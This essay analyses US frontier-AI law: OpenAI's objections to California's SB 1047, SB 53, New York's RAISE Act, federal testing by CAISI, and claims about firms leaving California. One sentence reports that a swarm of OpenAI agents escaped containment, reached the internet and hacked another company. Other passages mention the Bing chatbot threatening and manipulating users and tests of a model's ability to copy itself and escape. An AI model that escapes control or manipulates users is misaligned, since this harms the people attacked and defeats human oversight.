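The entry on audits in Illinois is an inference from two facts. Trahan's office says the federal bill would override these laws on several subjects, including outside audits, and neither California nor New York requires such audits.

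A company can obey all of the laws even though they differ. If somebody steals the weights of a large developer's model, California allows 15 days for the report, unless lives are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. The developer can send the same report to both states within 72 hours. It will still have to deal with two offices, and its lawyers will have to check two definitions of an incident, but this cost is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

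The similarity is deliberate. Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it close to SB 53, and Fiefia's bill in Utah used the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and the same 15-day deadline. The June draft in Congress also borrowed from California, defining catastrophic risk as SB 53 does, by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Here a state law gave Congress a model, as defenders of state lawmaking say state laws should.

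More than 130 civil society groups went further in a letter to congressional leaders, writing that the few state regulatory laws were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting" (Orlando Advocate, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*). That is accurate for the frontier laws but too generous for state AI law as a whole.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills of every kind in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Neither figure is much evidence about frontier models, and about $561 billion of the savings is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster adoption of AI, based on the association's own assumptions.

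The association's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of conflict at a debate on December 1, 2026. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he complained that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. This is the kind of contradiction that "patchwork" suggests, but it comes from online safety laws, not frontier safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act would leave state laws protecting minors in place. Schruers also warned that differing laws burden small businesses most, but the frontier laws mostly exempt them.

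The conflicting patchwork that Kwon predicted has not formed on frontier safety. This is weaker evidence against him than it would be if California had enacted SB 1047, the bill he was opposing. California instead enacted SB 53, which requires much less of companies, with no duty of reasonable care, no yearly audits and no required shutdown capability. Other states may have found it easy to follow California because SB 53 required so little. Had Newsom signed SB 1047, some states might have copied it, and others might have written lighter laws to attract developers.

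The agreement between the states is also recent. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and no court has had to interpret two of the three laws together. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in 2027, and November's elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments. At the December debate, Fiefia argued that a three-year freeze on state laws would be too long for a technology that changes so fast. That pace also makes it risky to assume that the next few state laws will follow California's as closely as New York's did.

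## Would a state law have weakened national security?

Kwon put national security first among his reasons for wanting federal rules. He made three claims in OpenAI's letter, about federal expertise in CBRN risks, the "dilution" of that expertise by state hiring, and competition with China, and each needs a separate answer. He did not say that testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself dangerous, or that SB 1047 would expose secrets. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, went further in *Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the bill risked making California "more vulnerable to global threats".

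### Wiener's reply and his two endorsers

Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that making AI companies test their products thoroughly for catastrophic harm "can only strengthen our national security". If a company's testers found before release that a new model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, the company could train the model to refuse, add filters or delay the release. Without the test, people who would exploit the problem might be the first to discover it.

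But Wiener was answering a claim Kwon had not made. Kwon could agree with all of this and still want a federal department to require the tests.

"Only" also goes slightly too far. The test records that SB 1047 required could have included the questions that drew dangerous answers, and auditors' access to those records would have given foreign spies one more target. The bill limited this risk by allowing redactions and by exempting the attorney general's copies of protocols and audit reports from the state's public records law.

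Wiener also cited two endorsers with long careers in defence. One was John (Jack) Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends ‘highly reasonable’ SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* (2024), Shanahan said SB 1047 "picks up where the White House Executive Order on AI left off" and dealt "at the state level" with the most dangerous near-term risks in practical ways. He also hoped it would lead to more discussion between the industry and federal, state and local governments.

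Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, warned that an adversary who stole a powerful AI system from a leading company would put everyone at risk. He welcomed the bill's cybersecurity requirements.

Kwon had named the defence agencies among the bodies with the right expertise, so it matters that a former head of the Pentagon's CBRN defence work saw no harm in a state law. But both men were retired from government and spoke for themselves, and neither discussed whether state hiring would weaken federal agencies.

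### Who can test a model for weapons risks?

Kwon's claim about expertise is most convincing for nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so a tester without a security clearance often cannot tell whether a model's answer about bomb design is dangerous or nonsense. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, test one of its models in a top-secret environment, which no California agency could have done.

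Biological expertise is more widely spread. In January 2024 OpenAI published the results of a test it had designed with a private biosecurity firm, Gryphon Scientific. In the test, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students each did tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students' scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

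SB 1047 would have left this work with the developers. A company could still have asked a federal agency to test its model and described the results in its safety and security protocol. It would also have had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two of the bodies that Kwon named. Federal agencies would have kept all their powers.

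The lack of federal expertise would have caused more trouble in court. To win, the attorney general would have had to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by testing its model poorly for nuclear risks. If the best evidence was classified, the state might not have been able to obtain it or show it to a jury. A federal regulator would have less difficulty with this, but still some. This is a good argument for keeping nuclear cases out of state courts, but a much weaker one against a state law that also covered cyberattacks and models acting on their own.

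### Would California have drained the pool of experts?

Kwon was right that few people understand both weapons and frontier models. The federal institute for AI safety was also small. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. If California had built a large agency, it could have hired people the institute needed.

The bill did not create such an agency. It added only an executive officer to the nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and only one of the nine had to be an expert in CBRN weapons. The bill barred members from occupations "incompatible" with their duties, which suggests a professor could have joined the Board and kept teaching.

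The rest of the work would have gone to the Government Operations Agency and to lawyers in the attorney general's office. Both offices would have needed some technical staff, or at least consultants. But they would not have tested models, which takes the most specialists.

A dilution argument would have fitted the June version of the bill better, because the Frontier Model Division described in the California Assembly committee's analysis would have needed its own staff.

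In January 2026 the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a ballot measure to create a state commission overseeing certain frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover. That cost is at least twice what Congress had provided for the federal institute in 2024, so a commission of that size could have competed with the institute for staff. SB 1047's Board would have had a narrower job and probably a much smaller budget.

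But Kwon wrote about "states", and his argument gets stronger if others copy California. If twenty states each set up a board with one seat for a CBRN expert, they would need twenty of them, some of whom might otherwise advise the federal government. Most could still do both jobs, since the boards would meet to approve rules and would not need their members every day.

The yearly audits might have needed more specialists than the state itself. If six companies each needed an audit team with five technical experts, the audits would require 30 experts, unless one firm audited several companies. Kwon did not mention this. A federal law with the same audit requirement, such as the FRONTIER Act, would create the same demand.

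AI companies also hire from this pool and can pay far more than any government. OpenAI employs people to test its own models for CBRN risks. If federal agencies are short of experts, Congress could do more by raising salaries there than by stopping California from appointing a board.

OpenAI has since been more open to state work on security. Its representative John Lindsay told California lawmakers at a later hearing that AI makes every step of a cyberattack more powerful and that less skilled criminals may use it to automate fraud and ransomware. He welcomed the state's own AI cyber defence programme, according to the CalMatters transcript. Such a programme also needs scarce experts, although cybersecurity specialists are much easier to find than nuclear weapons experts.

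### Altman's article and the competition with China

To support his claim about China, Kwon pointed to an article that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had published in the *Washington Post* on July 25, 2024. Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time", according to Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. He argued that the world must choose between AI that the United States and its allies lead and AI that authoritarian governments use to expand their power. He wanted Washington to lead a coalition of democracies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists four things he thought it should do:

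- protect AI companies better against theft and attack;
- build more data centres and power plants;
- develop a trade policy for AI, including clear rules on exports and foreign investment;
- create new international institutions to set norms for AI.

Only the federal government can control chip exports or negotiate treaties, and SB 1047 did not attempt to do either.

Weber had welcomed SB 1047 for its cybersecurity duties, so the bill and the article agreed on that point. The bill's identity checks on cloud customers also resembled a rule that the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies, partly out of concern about China. An operator might have had to follow two sets of identity checks, a small example of the fragmentation that Kwon feared.

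Altman also told Axios (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024) that both Washington and state governments needed to act with more urgency. Four weeks later, Kwon wrote that states should leave frontier models alone. The two statements seem to conflict, but Altman may have been thinking of data centres and power plants, and Kwon wanted the states' help with those too.

In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but thought his proposals did not go far enough to address the problem.

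The most interesting part of the China argument is Kwon's single sentence on open models. He wrote that balancing open and closed models involves trade-offs with investment rules and export controls, which federal authorities manage best.

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including the Chinese military, and no export control can bring them back. But publishing also spreads American technology. Developers in Kenya or Indonesia who build their products on a free American model are less likely to depend on a Chinese one, which is why Altman favoured sharing technology with such countries.

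A state law could disturb that balance without mentioning exports. Under SB 1047, a developer that published its model's weights would still have owed reasonable care over other people's modifications, so a cautious company might have kept its model closed. On July 30, 2024, three weeks before Kwon's letter, a Commerce Department agency had instead recommended that the federal government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them yet. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models.

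This argument for federal control is better than anything Kwon wrote about hiring. The president has reason to consider how a rule affects Kenyan software developers, while a governor or attorney general has little. But the bill's effect would have been modest because it covered only the most expensive models.

The rest of the China argument depends on whether SB 1047 would have slowed American companies more than federal rules would, and Kwon did not describe any lighter federal rules. The government's largest decisions about China's access to AI have concerned chips. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China, then reversed itself, and in December it agreed to allow sales of a more powerful one. No state safety law affected those decisions.

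### What happened to the federal bodies Kwon relied on

Kwon praised President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, describing it as something OpenAI had "signed on to" and as containing voluntary commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders, and the voluntary commitments came three months earlier. Part of the order was binding. Under the Defense Production Act, it required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

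SB 1047 took its computing threshold and its definition of a computing cluster from this order. Shanahan's remark that the bill picked up where the order left off was therefore accurate. The bill would have added duties to act on the test results, and it would have remained in force after a change of president.

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Senator Scott Wiener's office called the order's future "in doubt" while promoting SB 1047. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and five months after Kwon's letter. Three days later he signed a new order that told agencies to review and undo policies adopted under Biden's. The new order included no reporting requirement for developers.

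The US AI Safety Institute lasted longer. The Biden administration had set it up within NIST in late 2023 to test models and write guidance. Eight days after Kwon's letter, the institute announced agreements giving it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

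CAISI's new job was to be the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and best practice. Despite the new name, its core work changed little, and it still tests models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. All the main American developers had now agreed to let the government test their models before release.

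By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the companies had not yet released. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards so that its staff could see what a model could do without them. Experts from other agencies took part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. This is strong evidence for Kwon's claim about federal expertise, which a state board could not have matched.

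His claim about dilution is weaker, because the federal government itself caused the clearest loss of talent. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up shares in Anthropic and moved across the country to run CAISI. He was out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

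CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, so a future commerce secretary could change its role again or close it. Companies take part by choice, and the centre cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

In the spring of 2026, the White House considered a mandatory review of models before release. On August 3 it finalised a voluntary framework instead, without disclosing the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests concern models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government may have good reasons to hide the test questions, but there seems to be less reason to hide which companies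 take part or what happens when a model does badly.

NIST has been more open. In July 2026 it launched a separate platform that grades models in selected areas with exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). The exclusive data should make it harder for companies to train their models on the questions. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen Trump's Executive Order 14409 and argued that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

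That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped containment, gained access to the internet and hacked another technology company. California's SB 53 was in force, but Newsom's officials said that the incident did not trigger it, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 1047 might have required OpenAI to report the incident, because its reportable incidents included autonomous behaviour by a model. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

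The federal record since 2024 supports leaving the most sensitive testing to federal agencies, which have the clearances and experience and have used them, but it does not support leaving the rules to them as well. Biden's binding reporting duty came from an executive order that a later president could revoke, and the testing that continued after he left office depends on the companies' consent. SB 1047 would have created a legal duty to test, and federal experts could still have helped companies meet it.

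## Would the law have driven AI firms and engineers out of California?

Kwon also warned that SB 1047 would damage California's economy. His warning in OpenAI's letter combines three predictions:

- Engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere".
- Companies would incorporate in other places.
- Companies would not release their models in California.

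Only the prediction about engineers and entrepreneurs is Kwon's own. He took the other two predictions from the letter by Representative Zoe Lofgren that the House Science Committee Democrats published. Lofgren, whose district includes San Jose, called both "a real risk".

Kwon quoted that sentence but left out Lofgren's evidence for it. She wrote that the risk was "not entirely speculative", because Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in Europe. This is an example of a company withholding a model, but neither Lofgren nor Kwon named an AI company that had relocated to escape a safety law.

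"Incorporate" is also an odd word for what they feared, because a company can incorporate in a state without having an office there. Many large American companies do this in Delaware, and OpenAI is itself a Delaware company with its headquarters in San Francisco. California would lose little if more firms did the same, so Lofgren presumably meant that companies would move their headquarters and jobs elsewhere.

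### A developer that moves to Texas

Wiener called the warning a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024), and replied that the bill would apply to companies that offered their services to Californians, wherever they were headquartered.

If a developer had trained a covered model, moved its headquarters and staff from San Francisco to Austin, and kept selling to Californians, it would still have had the same safety duties and faced the same penalties under SB 1047. The move might have weakened the whistleblower provisions, because California's employment laws mainly protect people who work in California, but it would otherwise have given the company no advantage under the bill.

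If the company had also stopped selling to Californians, it would probably have escaped the law, since California would have had a weak case against a company that neither trained nor offered its model there. But it would have had to do both. If it had stayed in San Francisco and only blocked Californian users, it would still have been a developer, because the bill's definition depended on training a covered model, not on having customers in the state.

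Leaving the California market would be expensive. OpenAI's *Unlocking Economic Opportunity in the Golden State* (2025) counts over nine million weekly ChatGPT users in California, who send about 60 million, or 18 percent, of the 330 million messages that Americans send each day. If revenue were proportional to messages, a developer that earned $2 billion a year from Americans would give up about $360 million a year by leaving. Complying with SB 1047 would cost much less, even at $20 million a year. The developer would also lose business customers, since OpenAI counts more than 2,600 AI companies with headquarters in the state.

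Only a company that feared enormous damages would make that trade, and such a company would have reason to hesitate before releasing the model anywhere. Someone in Ohio could use the model to attack Los Angeles's water supply, and California might then try to sue even if the company had no customers in the state. Privacy law is different, because a company that holds no data about a state's residents has little liability under that state's privacy law.

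This makes Lofgren's example a poor guide to SB 1047. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment in Europe, but its dispute with regulators that summer was mainly about using Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts to train its models. Meta also planned to publish the weights, so it could only refuse people in the European Union a licence.

Wiener therefore answered the claim about companies moving but not the one about developers withholding models. A developer in Paris or Hangzhou with few Californian customers could have decided that serving them was not worth the trouble, so Californians might have lost access to some foreign models or received them late. That would have been a loss, though a smaller one than Kwon suggested in his letter, because the companies whose models Californians used most were in California or had large businesses there.

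### Founders and engineers

Wiener's reply also does not address part of the claim about entrepreneurs. Most founders would never have spent $100 million training a model, so SB 1047 would not have covered them in San Francisco or in Austin. The few who hoped to build frontier models would have faced the same duties in either city once they sold to Californians.

SB 1047 could still have affected where founders started companies, because they might have expected California to pass more laws, including ones that depend on a company's location, such as taxes and employment rules. Wiener's argument that the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based does not address this possibility. Any loss of startups would also be hard to measure, because a founder who starts a company in Austin instead of moving to San Francisco would not appear in a count of departures.

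Lofgren's worry about open models also applied to start-ups, because small companies build on the free models that large developers publish. If she was right, start-ups across the country would have lost those models, so moving from California to Texas would not have helped.

Engineers had even less reason to move. The bill would have placed no personal duties on ordinary staff, and it would have protected them if they reported a danger. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. They were a small, self-selected group, but they were the kind of people Kwon expected to leave. Engineers mostly go where the jobs are, so his prediction depended on companies hiring elsewhere or on the bill slowing the industry down.

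California also has advantages that SB 1047 would not have changed. Its courts do not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can leave one AI company and start a rival. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo said California was the best place in the world for AI research and called the fears of a mass exodus "contrived".

They could show that Kwon's fears were exaggerated, but not that he had made them up, as "contrived" implies. Lofgren, who had no company to protect, shared some of those fears.

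### Earlier threats to leave

Wiener said the technology industry had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and been wrong. In 2018 Google, Facebook and several telephone and cable companies funded the Committee to Protect California Jobs, which campaigned against the ballot measure that led to the law.

The privacy law took effect in January 2020, and some well-known companies left California afterwards. California Insider's *California’s Economy Grows More Dependent on AI* lists X, HP and Oracle, though the company that moved was Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and HP is still in Palo Alto. None of the three blamed the privacy law. Elon Musk, who owns X, said in July 2024 that he was moving it to Texas because of a California law about schools and pupils' gender identity. A month later he publicly supported SB 1047.

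The privacy law is a good comparison because it too applies to companies that do business in California, wherever they are based. An economic assessment for the state estimated that initial compliance would cost up to $55 billion. Companies paid to comply and stayed in the state, which suggests that an expensive law need not drive firms away if they can't avoid it by moving. But the privacy law did not hold a company responsible for catastrophes that other people caused with its product.

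Saunders and Kokotajlo cited OpenAI's own threat to leave Europe as a precedent. On May 24, 2023, Altman told journalists that the European Union's draft AI Act "would be overregulating". He said OpenAI would try to comply, but if it could not, "we will cease operations", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. On May 26 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has no plans to leave the EU* (2023). The company later announced offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich.

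The former employees' claim that OpenAI had "said the same thing" about Europe is only roughly true. Altman had made a conditional threat to stop serving customers there, while Kwon predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. European lawmakers rewrote their draft before passing it, so nobody learned whether OpenAI would have stayed under the version Altman disliked.

OpenAI's record in Europe gives Lofgren some support. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It released its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in the European Union until the end of February 2025. So OpenAI holds products back from places with strict rules, but usually for weeks or months. Companies outside California might have done something similar there if SB 1047 had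 become law.

### OpenAI's own offices

On the day of Kwon's letter, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused conversations about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation in California. The article, which also covered the letter, relied on one unnamed person who knew the company's property plans. The reported pause was the only sign at the time that a company was already acting on the warning.

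The pause was short. On September 23, 2024, The Real Deal's *OpenAI subleases 350K sf building in San Francisco’s Mission Bay* (2024) reported that OpenAI had subleased a six-storey building of 315,000 square feet, though the headline says 350,000. An unnamed source called it the city's biggest office lease of the year. CoStar News (2024) also reported that the agreement was final. OpenAI had been considering the building since April.

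Newsom did not veto SB 1047 until September 29, so OpenAI committed to more space in San Francisco while the bill could still have become law. Bloomberg's source may still have been right, because OpenAI could have paused its talks in August and resumed them when a veto looked more likely, after Newsom spoke publicly on September 17 of the bill's possible "chilling effect". But if OpenAI had expected the bill to drive its engineers away, it would have had good reason to wait another week for his decision.

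A year later, OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving for a different reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that they talked about moving if the state obstructed the company's plan to become a for-profit, with $19 billion of funding at risk. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. In this case, moving could at least have put pressure on the state, whose attorney general oversees charitable assets in California.

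The dispute ended with an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), signed on October 27, 2025, four weeks after SB 53 became law. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties, and to give 21 days' notice before moving them. The agreement attributes much of the company's growth to California and the access to talent there. Both sides had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI probably would not have made the promise if it had thought SB 53 was a reason to leave.

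OpenAI then grew quickly in the state:

| Where | New space reported in early 2026 | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | About 280,000 square feet | Over 1 million square feet |
| Mountain View, California | 450,000 square feet | 450,000 square feet |
| Bellevue, Washington | About 223,000 square feet | Over 272,000 square feet |

More than three-quarters of OpenAI's new office space was in California. The Californian figures come from *OpenAI surges past 1M sf of offices in SF* (Malone Méndez, 2026), and The Real Deal (2026) later confirmed the Mountain View lease. CoStar News (2026) reported the expansion in Bellevue, near Seattle, where Microsoft and Amazon employ many engineers. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI also planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026.

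These leases are weaker evidence about SB 53 than they look. OpenAI had promised the attorney general that it would stay, so it might have expanded in California even if it disliked the new law. It also needed space for thousands of new employees, which was easier to find near its existing staff.

### Where AI companies have located since SB 53

California already dominated the AI industry when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's 2025 report on the state's economy counted 33 of the 50 leading private AI companies there. According to Crunchbase figures in CryptoRank's *What's Fueling California's Record Run For Startup Funding?*, the state received 63 percent of American start-up funding in 2025 and 80 percent of AI funding.

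Investors have kept funding Californian companies. In August 2026 Industry Insider's *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn’t Stifled Venture Capital Investment* (2026), a reprint from the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that they had raised $366 billion in venture capital since January, followed by New York with $27 billion. The article puts California's share of the national total at around 90 percent, but also says that the state raised three times as much as the rest of the country, which would make its share 75 percent.

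OpenAI and Anthropic raised about half of the $366 billion between them, so the total is a poor guide to funding for other companies. If we use the lower share and exclude those two, California companies still raised about 60 percent of the remaining money. The 2026 figures come from PitchBook, which counts deals differently from Crunchbase, so they can be compared only roughly with those for 2025. Still, there is no sign that investors are abandoning the state.

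But funding is an imperfect measure of where people work. Venture capital counts towards the state where a company has its headquarters, even if it spends the money on a data centre in Texas. Jobs are more spread out than funding. California had just over 15 percent of AI-related job postings in the United States in 2024, only a little more than its share of the population. That figure includes ordinary employers that want AI skills, so it does not show where frontier researchers work. It also predates SB 53.

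The California Governor's Office (2025) also said in July 2025 that nearly four times as many companies had launched headquarters in California as had moved them out. That does not settle much either, because the ratio leaves out companies that moved in, and a state could have a high ratio while losing many of its largest employers.

No major AI developer appears to have left California, or kept a model from Californians, because of SB 53. Critics of the state's rules still warn of future departures. California Insider wrote that more technology companies could leave if the legislature added to its 2025 AI laws or if voters approved a tax on billionaires in November 2026. The proposed tax makes it harder to tell why a founder moved in 2026. The founder could have been avoiding the tax, since a person can avoid a tax on residents, unlike SB 53, by moving.

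OpenAI has since softened its warning. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it wrote that California could strengthen its economy only if the state "continues to create the conditions for AI to thrive here", but it did not predict that anyone would leave. A year later, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047, so its record can only partly test Kwon's prediction. Companies that accept a duty to publish their safety plans might have reacted differently to yearly audits and lawsuits over whether they had taken reasonable care. But moving would not have exempted a developer that wanted Californian customers from SB 1047, so the heavier law would not have given it more reason to leave. It is less certain whether companies would have released some models late in California or not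 at all, because no developer has yet had to decide whether to offer a model there under a law as demanding as SB 1047.

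## Did the letter contradict OpenAI's earlier calls for regulation?

Fifteen months before Kwon wrote to Wiener, Sam Altman had asked the Senate for rules that were in one respect tougher than SB 1047. On May 16, 2023, a Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI, and Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses how they would regulate it. Altman answered with three proposals:

- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.
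- Safety standards would include specific tests that a model must pass before release. Altman's example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.
- Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards. The transcript on HygoNews has this answer and the one on testing.

In his written testimony, Altman also called it "vital" that companies have their models tested internally and externally before release and publish the results. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan quoted this back to him in an August 8, 2024 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2024).

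Altman's licensing plan would have given the government more power than SB 1047. Under his plan, a company would have needed an agency's permission to operate, and a very capable model would have had to pass tests that the company had not chosen. Under SB 1047, the company would have designed its own tests, judged the results and released the model without asking permission. If the state disagreed, it would have had to go to court. Both plans included outside audits.

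Altman proposed a "U.S. or global" agency, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), and did not suggest that states should do any of this. Six days after the hearing, he and two other OpenAI founders wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. They wanted to exempt less capable models from such rules.

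Some journalists doubted his motives at the time. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) argued that technology executives had learned not to oppose regulation openly and instead campaigned for the kind they preferred.

### An email from 2015

In their letter to Newsom, Saunders and Kokotajlo also cited a much broader statement, quoting Altman as saying that "obviously [OpenAI would] comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Taken literally, "all regulation" includes SB 1047.

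The former employees gave no date for the line, but linked to its source, Elon Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which opened his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk's lawyers quoted it from an email that Altman sent him on May 25, 2015, more than six months before OpenAI was incorporated. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. He was proposing that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project" for AI, with a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world. Altman wrote "we'd", which the former employees replaced with "OpenAI would" in brackets.

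The substitution is defensible because OpenAI grew out of this proposal. But a reader who doesn't follow the link would probably mistake the line for a public statement of company policy, when it was a private pitch to a possible backer, made before the lab existed. Musk's lawyers also chose which emails to quote, and they were trying to show that Altman had broken his word. According to Fortune (2024), Musk withdrew this complaint in June 2024, the day before a judge was due to rule on whether to dismiss it, and filed a new suit in August.

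Altman held this view publicly at the time. According to Musk, Altman had written in favour of government regulation in March 2015, and the two then began drafting an open letter about AI to the US government. The email is therefore good evidence of what Altman thought in 2015, but weak evidence that OpenAI had promised anything. The Senate testimony better supports the former employees' point.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

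OpenAI's voluntary commitments were more specific than anything Altman said in public. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that OpenAI and six other American companies had agreed to eight commitments. These applied only to models more powerful than the ones then available, such as GPT-4.

The companies promised to have their own staff and independent experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. The subjects included biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also promised to guard unreleased weights against theft, reward outsiders who found weaknesses, and publish a report on each major new model. Other promises concerned labels for AI-generated images and sound, research on bias, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

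An Associated Press report, published by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the Biden White House called the companies' commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and wrote that new laws and enforcement would be necessary. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

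The second set of promises came on May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies from several countries, including OpenAI, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, decide in advance which risks would be unacceptable, and explain how they would stay below those limits. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a system at all if they could not reduce its risks enough.

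Kwon's mistaken remark that OpenAI had "signed on to" Biden's executive order looks like careless drafting, because earlier in the letter OpenAI had described the commitments and the order separately and in the right sequence. But the remark still blurred the difference between a company's promise and a government's order, which was what the former employees were arguing about.

### Who the former employees were, and what they alleged

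William Saunders had been a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, had researched governance on its policy staff. In June 2024 both signed an open letter by current and former AI employees that asked companies to let staff warn the public about risks. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 later opened with that letter.

Their letter on the bill went to Newsom, McGuire and the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas. The copy cited earlier is dated August 22, while a web copy with essentially the same text, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), is dated August 23. The two men wrote that they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop" them. They were "disappointed but not surprised" that the company was lobbying against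 the bill.

They then gave five reasons why the public should not rely on OpenAI's word:

- **Exit agreements.** OpenAI had told departing staff to give up the right ever to criticise the company or lose vested shares, which could be worth millions of dollars.
- **The test in India.** GPT-4 had gone into use there too early, in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures.
- **Bing.** OpenAI supplied the technology for the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, which then threatened users and tried to manipulate them.
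- **Security.** OpenAI claimed to have strict controls despite a major breach, and had dismissed a colleague partly for raising concerns about security.
- **Departures.** Leading safety researchers had left, including co-founders. One of them, who had led research on controlling AI systems smarter than humans, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Warren and Trahan's letter supports the first two and adds details. The exit agreements were real, but OpenAI had stopped using them. Kwon had told a group of senators on July 31, three weeks before he wrote to Wiener, that the company had voided the terms for all current and former employees, which Saunders and Kokotajlo did not mention.

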